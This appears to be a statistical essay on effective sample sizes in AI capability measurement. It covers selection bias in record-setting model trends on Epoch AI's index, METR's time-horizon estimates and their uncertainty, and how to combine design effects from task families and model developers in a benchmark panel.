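Suppose 20 equally capable models come out one after another, and their measured scores differ only by random error. The first sets a record by default, the second beats it half the time, the third beats both a third of the time, and so on. On average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 = 3.6 of them will set a record. Each record is higher than the last, so a line fitted to the record scores must rise even though the models haven't improved. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the 20 will score about 2.8 points too high on average. Over three years that adds at most about a point a year, which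 can't explain a rise of 14.

The effect on the scatter may be more serious. Keeping only record-setters leaves out every disappointing model, so the remaining scores follow the trend line more closely than the scores of all releases would. A period without progress also adds no points, so the fit doesn't reflect the pause until a model sets the next record. According to Epoch AI's data, no model released between 9 June and 13 August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, while the trend line rose by 2.5 points.

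Some records are also nearly repeats of earlier ones. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models. Two of those, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that use more computation, and they scored only 0.45 and 0.29 points higher than the originals. The uncertainty in a typical score is several times larger than these gains, so the two models may count as records only because of measurement error.

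### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and curves that bend upward. It fits each curve to the early data, measures how well the curve predicts the following six months, then adds one more observation and repeats.

The analysis uses four versions of the data. One uses record-setting models, and another uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set records, which avoids the selection problem. The other two give the best available score for every day, either holding it constant between records or joining the records with straight lines. These daily versions have hundreds of rows but no more information than the records they are built from. So when Epoch AI tests whether the best-fitting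 curve would still fit best with some data missing, it drops single releases from the first two versions but blocks of consecutive days from the daily ones.

Three of four measures of capability (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed a clear acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

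The three positive results do not independently confirm one another because they cover largely the same models, so an unusually strong release raises all three. Epoch AI also points out that all three focus on programming and mathematics.

None of the eight curves allows for random deviations that persist from one model to the next. A random walk has fast and slow periods even when its drift never changes, and a test that compares only smooth curves will count these as changes in the underlying rate. In the published ECI scores, the difference in slope between reasoning and non-reasoning models is about six standard errors under independent scatter, but only about two if both series are random walks. Two standard errors are still evidence of acceleration, but the evidence is somewhat weaker because Epoch AI chose where to divide the data after seeing the results.

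Ho and colleagues also tested an automatic alarm, which finds the date at which the slope changes most and goes off if the later slope is steep enough relative to the earlier one. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But it also went off in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. Even if the alarm never missed a real acceleration, its going off should raise a 50% belief in acceleration only to about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating it as a reason to investigate further.

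On real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the threshold of 2. Epoch AI later reported a similar break on the ECI scale, with progress rising from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The present estimates of 6 and 14 points a year come from dividing the models by type instead of by date.

### One result above the trend

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call this a notable jump but caution that it is "just one data point". The trend from the 13 earlier models predicted about 168, with a 90% band from roughly 164 to 174, so the score was at its upper edge.

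The table shows what happens if Fable 5.2 becomes the fourteenth record-setter. Rates and standard errors are in ECI points per year.

| Assumption | Rate from 13 models | Standard error | Rate with Fable 5.2 | Gap between Fable 5.2 and its predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scatter | 14.2 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 4.3 standard errors |
| Deviations that fade | 14.5 | 1.4 | 16.4 | 2.4 standard errors |
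| Random walk with drift | 14.9 | 3.5 | 17.3 | 1.6 standard errors |

Adding the new result changes the estimated rate most under the random walk, where that result is least surprising. The regression estimate depends on the scores of all 14 models, whereas the random-walk estimate depends only on the first and last scores. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the record rose 11.5 points in 153 days, a pace of 27.5 points a year. Those 153 days are 19% of the period, so that pace gets 19% of the weight in the random-walk estimate. The estimate changes by only 0.7 of its original standard error, which is no reason to think the underlying rate has changed.

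Under independent scatter, adding the model moves the estimate by more than two of its original standard errors and raises its standard error from 0.6 to 0.8, despite the extra observation. But if the scores are exact, a model 4.3 standard errors from its prediction is strong evidence against a single line with small independent scatter. An analyst who keeps this assumption should therefore suspect that the trend has changed, rather than simply adopt a rate of 15.6. Epoch AI's band makes the result look less extreme because it allows for errors in the scores.

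These calculations leave out GPT-6 Astra, which held the record at 169 before Fable 5.2. Including it would change the first two rows but not the third, since a random walk's estimated drift depends only on the endpoints. The scores also come from slightly different methods, because Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian calculation in the autumn (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how the calculation handles perfect scores. If Fable 5.2's score were one point too high, the rates in the last rows would fall by 0.3 to 0.5 points a year.

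*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as sharing the top of the index with Fable 5.2. This second high score is further evidence of faster progress if the models' deviations from the trend are independent, but it adds little if both models benefit from the same recent advance. If GPT-6.2 Astra only equals the record, a trend based on record-setters excludes it.

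## How many observations METR's time-horizon data contain

METR measures capability in human working time. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to complete tasks on which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should solve about half of the tasks that take a skilled professional two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 26 models and 228 tasks in 79 families. METR has typically run each model eight times on each task, although its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now gives six. If every model had attempted every task eight times, the data would contain 5,928 model-task pairs and about 47,000 attempts.

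| Task set | Tasks | Tasks with public statements | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 | Very short software tasks, many taking seconds |
| HCAST | 157 | 28 | Software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 5 | Machine-learning research problems that take a working day |

METR measures a task's human time by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are rarest for the longest tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced this suite in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have a measured time.

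### From success rates to a horizon

METR fits a separate curve for each model. If t is a task's human time and h is the model's horizon, the predicted success rate is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

The slope β determines how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original suite, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would solve 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

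Families contain between 1 and 20 tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting every task fully and counting each family once. For a simple average, the most precise weight for a task in a family of m is proportional to 1/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. This equals 1/√m when ρ = 1/(1 + √m), so the square-root rule is ideal if results correlate at about 0.33 in families of four and 0.2 in families of 16.

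METR calculates the interval for a horizon with a three-level bootstrap, which redraws task families with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task, and refits the curve. The interval covers sampling error in the families, tasks and attempts. It is probably slightly too wide for that purpose, because redrawing families already reproduces most of the variation that redrawing tasks and attempts adds again. It doesn't cover errors in the human times, a wrong shape for the curve, or differences between the suite and the work people care about.

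METR also runs the bootstrap separately for each model. That is fine for one model's horizon, but the intervals don't show how strongly two models' errors are correlated.

### Why tasks count unequally

Suppose the slope is known and only the horizon is uncertain. If y is an attempt's result (1 or 0, as before), the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to it. Its derivative with respect to log₂ h is β(y − p). The variance of this derivative is the *information* in one attempt:

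$$I = \beta^2\,p(1-p).$$

The information from independent attempts adds up, and the standard error of log₂ h is one over the square root of the total information. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as success or failure becomes certain. The table applies this calculation to a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6.

| Human time of task | Predicted success | p(1 − p) | Tasks needed to match one 12-hour task |
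|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 77% | 0.178 | 1.4 |
| 45 minutes | 92% | 0.076 | 3.3 |
| 11 minutes | 97% | 0.026 | 10 |
| 3 minutes | 99% | 0.008 | 31 |

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, points out that the model's 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost nothing to that estimate. By the formula, if the curve is right, those 82 tasks together provide less information about the horizon than four tasks of about 12 hours would.

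The same formula can turn a published interval into an effective sample size. An attempt at a task exactly at the horizon has information β²/4, so n independent ones give a squared standard error of 4/(nβ²). Solving for n gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{4}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{SE}^2},$$

with the standard error measured in doublings. The last column below applies this to METR's intervals. The counts are calculations made for this comparison, not METR's figures.

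| Model | Horizon (95% interval) | Equivalent independent attempts at the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes (32–106) | 57 |
| o3 | 121 minutes (74–201) | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes (117–480) | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes (170–729) | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (5.3–66 hours) | 13 |

Cotra (2026) reported the interval for Opus 4.6 in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. Each model made about 1,800 attempts. The counts assume a slope of 0.6 for every model. A slope of 0.8 would lower every count by 44%, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single count.

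Adding long tasks can raise the effective count a great deal. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the old suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes, which implies an effective count of about 14. On the new suite, the effective count is 39, nearly three times as high, although the total number of tasks rose by only a third.

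Repeated attempts at the same task add much less information. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on every mixed task were 50%, two attempts at one task would correlate at 0.67, and eight attempts would carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Nguyen and Fithian found the same redundancy across the panel, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The expected share was about 60% if attempts were independent given a task's length.

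Human time must also predict difficulty for tasks near a model's horizon to locate that horizon. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If difficulty rises at a fifth of the usual rate around a model's horizon, the effective slope there is a fifth as steep and the horizon's standard error is five times as large. This mainly affects GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

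The ability estimates behind the horizons hardly changed. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The data evidently contain more information about how capable the GPT-4-era models are than about how long their horizons are in minutes.

### Errors that neighbouring models share

Some tasks are easier or harder for AI models than their length suggests. Let δ<sub>i</sub> be the number of doublings by which task i is easier than expected. With a fixed slope, and if the deviations are small, the resulting error in log₂ h is approximately

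$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

This is an average of the deviations, weighted by the information in each task. Two models with similar horizons have nearly the same weights, so an unexpectedly easy four-hour task raises both horizons by nearly the same amount. If tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of human time, the slope is 0.6, and each task's deviation is the same for both models, the errors in the two horizons correlate as follows.

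| Ratio of the two horizons | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Real correlations will be lower, because some tasks suit one model in particular and each model's results also vary independently by chance. Suppose two models' horizons differ by about a factor of two, each horizon has a standard error of half a doubling, and task deviations shared by the models account for between half and four-fifths of that error variance. The longer horizon must then be about 1.6 to 2.0 times the shorter one for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 2.6 times if the errors were independent.

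METR's change of evaluation software shows that a paired test can detect a difference even when separate intervals overlap. In January 2026, METR moved its evaluations from Vivaria, a system it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source one. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes under Vivaria (4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 minutes under Inspect (2.8 to 12.4). These intervals overlap heavily, but a paired test across tasks found that GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher under Vivaria.

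*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously stronger. Lawrence Chan of METR replied under the post that the uncertainty comes largely from the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant. Another METR researcher had written more cautiously in January that the error bars for comparisons are a bit smaller and that a 10% or 20% lead over the previous best model means little.

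I think whether the data can separate two models depends on the size of the gap between their horizons. The intervals for o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap between 170 and 201 minutes, but their horizons differ by a factor of 2.6, which is more than two standard errors even without pairing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of 1.5, which is probably too little to separate them even with pairing. A 10% lead is far too small for this suite to detect.

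### What a few tasks can change

In March 2026, just after correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a fifth, METR tested how much its horizons depend on other choices in the analysis. It concluded that the largest source of uncertainty was the choice of tasks, often a factor of two in each direction.

The clearest example came from leaving out the 34 public tasks, which make up 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all of this drop to RE-Bench, which has five tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at three of them, where Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0%, 25% and 50% of the time. On a fourth, the success rate rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 86% for Opus 4.6.

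Opus 4.6 could have been trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not been, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 also seems unusually good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench. METR took the result mainly to show how much a few tasks can matter. A 40% drop is 0.74 doublings, which is within the model's very wide interval.

Short tasks can matter too, despite their lack of information. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A better record produced a lower score. The reason is that METR estimates the slope as well as the horizon, and the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the slope is

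$$(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)(y-p).$$

A failure eight doublings below the horizon therefore has about 12 times as much influence on the fitted slope as a failure one doubling below it, and a few careless mistakes on trivial tasks flatten the curve. Because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, there is little data on long tasks to offset this, and the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The information formula gives a task's contribution to precision assuming the curve is right, so it doesn't limit how much a task can distort the fit when the curve is wrong.

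METR compared this curve with alternatives in a *leave-one-family-out* test. For each model and family, it refitted the curve without that family and predicted the model's results on it. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because results on related tasks would have helped predict the missing one. A version in which all models share one slope predicted best, and it lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to a little over eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the shared slope predicts better than separate slopes, on 11 of their 12 measures. One model's results apparently contain too little information to estimate its slope well in addition to its horizon.

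Nguyen and Fithian's curves, which allow difficulty to flatten, did better still on all 12 measures. But they judged the improvement using families as the unit, which gave them 79 observations. For most individual models the interval was too wide to show a difference, and the evidence for the better curve appears only when they pool all 26 models.

Errors in the human times also affect every model's curve, because all the curves use the same times. METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Very long recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR could not rule out any effect from no change to a 60% reduction.

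ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the time humans take on tasks through the whole analysis. This widened the intervals for horizons by 14%, which would cut the effective counts above by about 23%. A systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

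### The objection that 2025 rested on 14 tasks

The best-known small-sample criticism of the time-horizon chart, from December 2025, is that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which frontier models' horizons moved through that year. Solving one or two more of these tasks could noticeably raise a model's horizon. The critic also noted that the task topics were public and were mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, which developers were already training their models to solve.

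If the curve is right, more than the 14 tasks between one and four hours inform a two-hour horizon, because the curve's slope is shallow and tasks well outside that range still count. With tasks spread evenly over log time, the total information is the same as if every task within a window of 4/β doublings counted fully and the rest didn't count. For β = 0.6 the window is 6.7 doublings wide, compared with two for the one-to-four-hour range. At seven tasks per doubling, it contains about 47 tasks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4 on the old suite, 44 to 144 minutes, implies an effective count of 58, which is of the same order.

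But the larger count depends on the curve, and the critic gave a good example of the curve fitting badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but none of the six or so between two and four hours. The curve passed below its results on the shorter tasks and put its horizon at 59 minutes. An estimate of how models perform on two-hour tasks, made without using results from shorter and longer ones, does rest on only about 14 observations. Every frontier model of 2025 attempted the same 14 tasks, so testing more models would not have averaged out the tasks' peculiarities.

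The critic also found that a model's overall success rate, combined with a constant slope, reproduces the trend without any record of which tasks the model solved. This is less damaging than it may seem, because when all tasks have the same slope and known difficulties, the total number of successes contains all the information about ability, a standard result in test theory. The horizon then converts the overall score into hours, which is useful only if the human times are useful.

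METR's main reply was that the trend is much more certain than any single model's horizon. A co-author of the original study wrote in January 2026 that its important results were the long-run slope and the forecast based on it, not the exact horizon of any one model. Horizons rose from a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 13 doublings. An error of one doubling in the latest horizon changes that total by only about 8%. The reply is convincing for the six-year average, but less so for the claim that progress sped up in 2024, because the short period since then contains fewer doublings and fewer models.

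### Four growth curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, asked which forecasts the panel can support. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon, then fits a line through the horizons. Moss combined both steps in a Bayesian model in which each task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random deviation. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time.

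A straight line in ability means the horizon doubles at a steady rate. The quadratic and power-law curves bend upward, and the saturating curve levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, with scores at most about six points apart, but they give different dates for when the 50% horizon will reach a given length.

| Growth curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
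|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The reason is the small number of models and the length of the record. Suppose releases are evenly spaced and scatter independently around the true curve. At the end of the record, the fitted value has a standard error 1.5 times as large for a quadratic as for a straight line, so the two are hard to tell apart there. One record length beyond the end, the quadratic's standard error is 5.6 times as large as the line's. More tasks would reduce the scatter but not change these ratios.

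Thomas Kwa of METR suggested in a comment that data going back to GPT-2 would be evidence against some of the curves. Moss refitted the curves with all available models, and their scores were even closer, at most about three points apart. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely moved the estimated date from the starting assumption.

If the straight line is right, though, the panel determines its slope fairly well. Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, but cautions that all these intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

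The panel contains much less information about 80% horizons. Moss argued that METR's figures were about ten times too long because METR ignored differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR replied that the slope of METR's curve already accounts for those differences, and Moss withdrew the explanation. The estimates still differ. For the newest model in the first version of the post, Moss estimated about 5 minutes and METR 42. The statistician's own Bayesian model gave recent models horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspects that the gap depends on how each analysis handles tasks whose human times are only estimates.

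### METR's suite in late 2026

By spring 2026, the best models were too strong for the suite. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Chan had already described Opus 4.6's horizon as beyond what the suite could accurately measure. When a model passes nearly every task, few tasks provide information about its horizon.

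On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

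Longer tasks provide information near the frontier, where the old suite no longer did. Measured human times are hardest to get for these tasks, so the estimates become more precise but also more exposed to timing errors that all models share. A doubling time of 3.6 months is just below Moss's interval, but this difference is not evidence of acceleration by itself, because the tasks have changed as well as the models.

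Some judgements about the strongest models rest on very few tasks. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and concluded that it was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked automatically. METR based this conclusion primarily on a sample of one such task, a speed contest in training a small language model on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic.

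### Separate counts for a horizon, a comparison and the doubling time

The doubling time needs a separate count of independent observations. *Time Horizon 1.1* has 11 models that were state of the art on release. Their horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161. Neighbouring models share task errors that distant models mostly don't, so these errors behave like deviations from the trend that fade over time.

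Suppose 11 releases are evenly spaced over 2.7 years at this pace, with errors correlated as in the table for pairs of models. The 11 models provide only as much information about the average level of the horizons as 1.4 independent models would. They provide as much about the slope as about 4.8 would, because errors common to early and late models cancel. This fits ErnestScribbler's finding that a timing error can more than double every horizon while hardly affecting the doubling time. If each horizon has a standard error of half a doubling, the interval for the doubling time is 110 to 161 days, compared with 117 to 150 if the errors were independent. The wider interval is close to METR's published one, though real releases are not evenly spaced and their errors differ in size.

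| Question | Nominal count | Approximate independent observations | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's horizon | About 1,800 attempts | 13 to 82 attempts at the horizon | Calculated here from METR's intervals, with a slope of 0.6 |
| Ratio of two horizons about a factor of two apart | The same attempts for each model | Two to four times as many as for one horizon | Calculated here, assuming that half to four-fifths of the error is shared |
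| Doubling time since 2023 | 11 frontier models (METR's count) | About 5 models | Calculated here, counting only errors from shared tasks |

The count of five accounts only for the error from sampling these tasks rather than others. METR's change of suite suggests that the choice of tasks can matter more than that. The new suite kept 155 of the old one's 170 tasks, yet the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR notes that the new figure is within the old interval, but that interval shows how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. If all tasks counted equally, a change this large between suites that overlap so much would be about three standard errors. That calculation understates the influence of the added long tasks, and the two sets of models also differed. Still, the size of the change supports METR's view that the new tasks come from a slightly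 different distribution of difficulty.

The count also doesn't allow for chance variation in the models. METR's bootstrap, like Epoch AI's, keeps the models fixed. If the models' deviations accumulate as a random walk, only the first and last horizons matter, and the suite measures the last one worst.

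## Combining the corrections into one estimate

Earlier sections corrected the invented panel in three separate ways. Allowing for the crossing of tasks and models cut its 4,000 cells to an effective 84. Allowing for task families cut the 200 tasks to 80, and allowing for shared developers cut the 20 models to 8. A single estimate has to include all three corrections, and each belongs to a different part of the variance. The following order keeps them apart:

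1. State the target quantity, the population it covers and the unit of the count.
2. Decide which parts of the panel are fixed and which are samples.
3. Estimate the variance components.
4. Replace the counts of tasks and models with their effective counts.
5. Add up the variance and convert it into an effective size.
6. Vary the assumptions.
7. Check the whole calculation on simulated data.

### The calculation for models in general

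The target is the average success rate of models in general on tasks of this kind. A yearly trend would need a separate count. The unit of counting is an independent cell, whose task and model appear in no other cell. The claim extends to code bases and developers outside the panel, so tasks, families, models and developers are treated as samples.

The variance components are again 0.06 for tasks, 0.03 for models, 0.05 for their interaction and 0.06 for attempts. Models from one developer resemble one another, so the variance of the 20 model averages would understate the variance among models in general, by about 8% on average in this panel. An analyst can avoid this by estimating the variance between developers and the variance within them separately, then adding the two to get the model component.

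Suppose the task effects correlate at 0.5 within families and the model effects at 0.5 within developers. Raw results correlate less than these effects because they also contain interaction and luck. In this panel, one model's success rates on two tasks from the same family would correlate at only about 0.25. Mistakenly using 0.25 as the correlation between task effects would give 114 effective tasks instead of 80.

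With n<sub>T</sub> and n<sub>M</sub> for the effective numbers of tasks and models, the crossed formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{n_M} + \frac{\sigma_{TM}^2}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJK}.$$

| Source | Variance component | Count used | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.06 | 80 | 0.00075 |
| Models | 0.03 | 8 | 0.00375 |
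| Task-by-model interaction | 0.05 | 4,000 | 0.0000125 |
| Attempts | 0.06 | 20,000 | 0.000003 |

The total variance is about 0.00452, which gives a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. One independent cell has a variance of 0.152, so the effective sample size of the 4,000 cells is 0.152/0.00452, or about 34.

The unit matters if someone uses this number in another formula. A single attempt has a variance of 0.20, so the same data are equivalent to about 44 independent attempts. Treating the 34 cells as 34 single attempts would give a standard error of 7.7 percentage points instead of 6.7.

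In a balanced panel, the analyst can estimate the total variance without knowing either correlation. The estimate is the variance of the 50 family averages divided by 50, plus the variance of the five developer averages divided by 5, minus the small remainder term from the earlier shortcut. On average this gives 0.00077 + 0.00377 − 0.00002, the same total as before.

### Why the design effects do not multiply

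Families and developers each have a design effect of 2.5. Dividing the earlier figure of 84 by both design effects gives about 13, which is far too low.

A design effect applies only to the part of the variance that its correlation affects. Similar tasks within a family make the average difficulty of the 200 tasks less certain, but they don't affect how well 20 models represent models in general. Dividing by both design effects also applies the family correction to the models and the developer correction to the tasks. The result of 13 is what the formula would give for 32 effective tasks and 3.2 effective models.

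The correct overall factor is an average of the separate design effects, weighted by each source's share of the variance before the correction. Tasks and models each have a design effect of 2.5 and together account for nearly all of the variance, so the overall factor is 2.49. Dividing 84 by 2.49 gives 34 again. An average can't exceed its largest member, so two design effects of 2.5 can't combine into their product, 6.25.

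The opposite mistake is to multiply the effective counts, 80 × 8, and report 640 cells. That would be right if the panel contained only interactions and the correlation between any two cells equaled the correlation between their tasks times the correlation between their models. Multiplying ignores that all 20 models share each task and all 200 tasks share each model.

### Changing the assumptions

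Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Effective cells | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 34 | 6.7 |
| Correlation within developers of 0.2 | 48 | 5.6 |
| Correlation within developers of 0.8 | 26 | 7.7 |
| Additional correlation of 0.1 between developers | 22 | 8.3 |
| Correlation within families of 0.2 | 36 | 6.5 |
| Correlation within families of 0.8 | 32 | 6.9 |
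| Identical interactions for each developer and family | 32 | 6.9 |
| Claim limited to these five developers | 100 | 3.9 |

The assumptions about developers matter much more than those about tasks, so an analyst's time is better spent finding out how the models are related than refining a rough figure for the task families. The last row shows that the choice of population matters more than either correlation. If the claim covers only models that these five developers might make, differences between developers no longer add uncertainty, and the effective sample size triples.

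It also helps to recompute the average with each developer left out in turn. *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends reporting these estimates, because a large change reveals a group with unusual influence. In the invented panel, removing one developer would typically move the average by about 3 points. For a plain average over equal groups, the sum of the squared changes times 4/5 equals the variance of the developer averages divided by 5, so the deletions also provide the developer term of the shortcut.

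### How uncertain the effective number is

The table assumes a value for the correlation within developers, but an analyst would normally estimate it from the panel. Five developer averages give only four degrees of freedom for estimating how much developers differ. If the effects are normally distributed and the estimated correlation is 0.5, its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.91. With the model component held at 0.03, the effective sample size is 59 at the lower end of that interval and 24 at the upper end.

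The model component is uncertain too. Repeating the study many times with five new developers each time would give estimates of effective size that average about 45, although the true value is 34. The middle 95% of them would run from about 17 to 110. The average is too high because five developers sometimes happen to be alike, which makes the estimated variance very small and the effective size very large. A surprisingly high effective size from a few developers is therefore suspect.

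This gets much worse with even fewer groups. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* used three models and estimated the variance between them at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The upper end is 54 times the estimate, even though the study had 7,200 simulated ratings.

The estimated developer component can also be negative, which would happen in about one panel in 15 here. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, sets negative components to zero but takes them to mean that the design cannot separate the effect from noise. It would be a mistake to drop developers from the calculation because the estimate is negative, or to test their correlation and ignore it if it is not significant. With five developers of four models each, the usual test at the 5% level would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about a third of the time. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns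 that choosing the grouping by such a test produces too many false positives. One rule of thumb it discusses is to use the grouping that gives the largest standard error, which is safer but can make intervals unnecessarily wide.

The uncertainty also widens the interval for the average. Subtracting one from the smaller number of clusters, as advised earlier, gives four degrees of freedom. The critical value from the t distribution is then 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval is 28% plus or minus 18.7 points, or roughly 9% to 47%.

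More data from the same five developers would not establish why their scores differ. Suppose two of them entered the field last year and their models score high. Those models are also recent and built with recent methods, so the high scores could reflect the developer, the date or the method. If release dates account for half of the variance between developers, and the claim is about models released on the same dates, the effective sample size rises from 34 to about 50. An analyst could adjust the five developer averages for date and one method, but that would leave only two degrees of freedom.

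### A simulation check

A simulation shows whether the procedure works when the right answer is known. Adding random effects directly to a success rate of 28% would often produce rates below zero, so it is better to give each attempt a hidden score and count it as a success if the score is above zero. The following recipe reproduces the invented panel:

1. Draw normally distributed effects with mean zero: 50 for families (variance 0.25), 200 for tasks (0.23), 5 for developers (0.13), 20 for models (0.13) and 4,000 for task-model pairs (0.16).
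2. For each of the 20,000 attempts, add its five effects, a new random draw for luck (variance 0.10) and the constant −0.59. Record a success if the sum is positive.
3. Analyse the resulting panel exactly as if it were real. Save the average, its estimated variance, the interval and the effective size.
4. Repeat with new draws at least 2,000 times.

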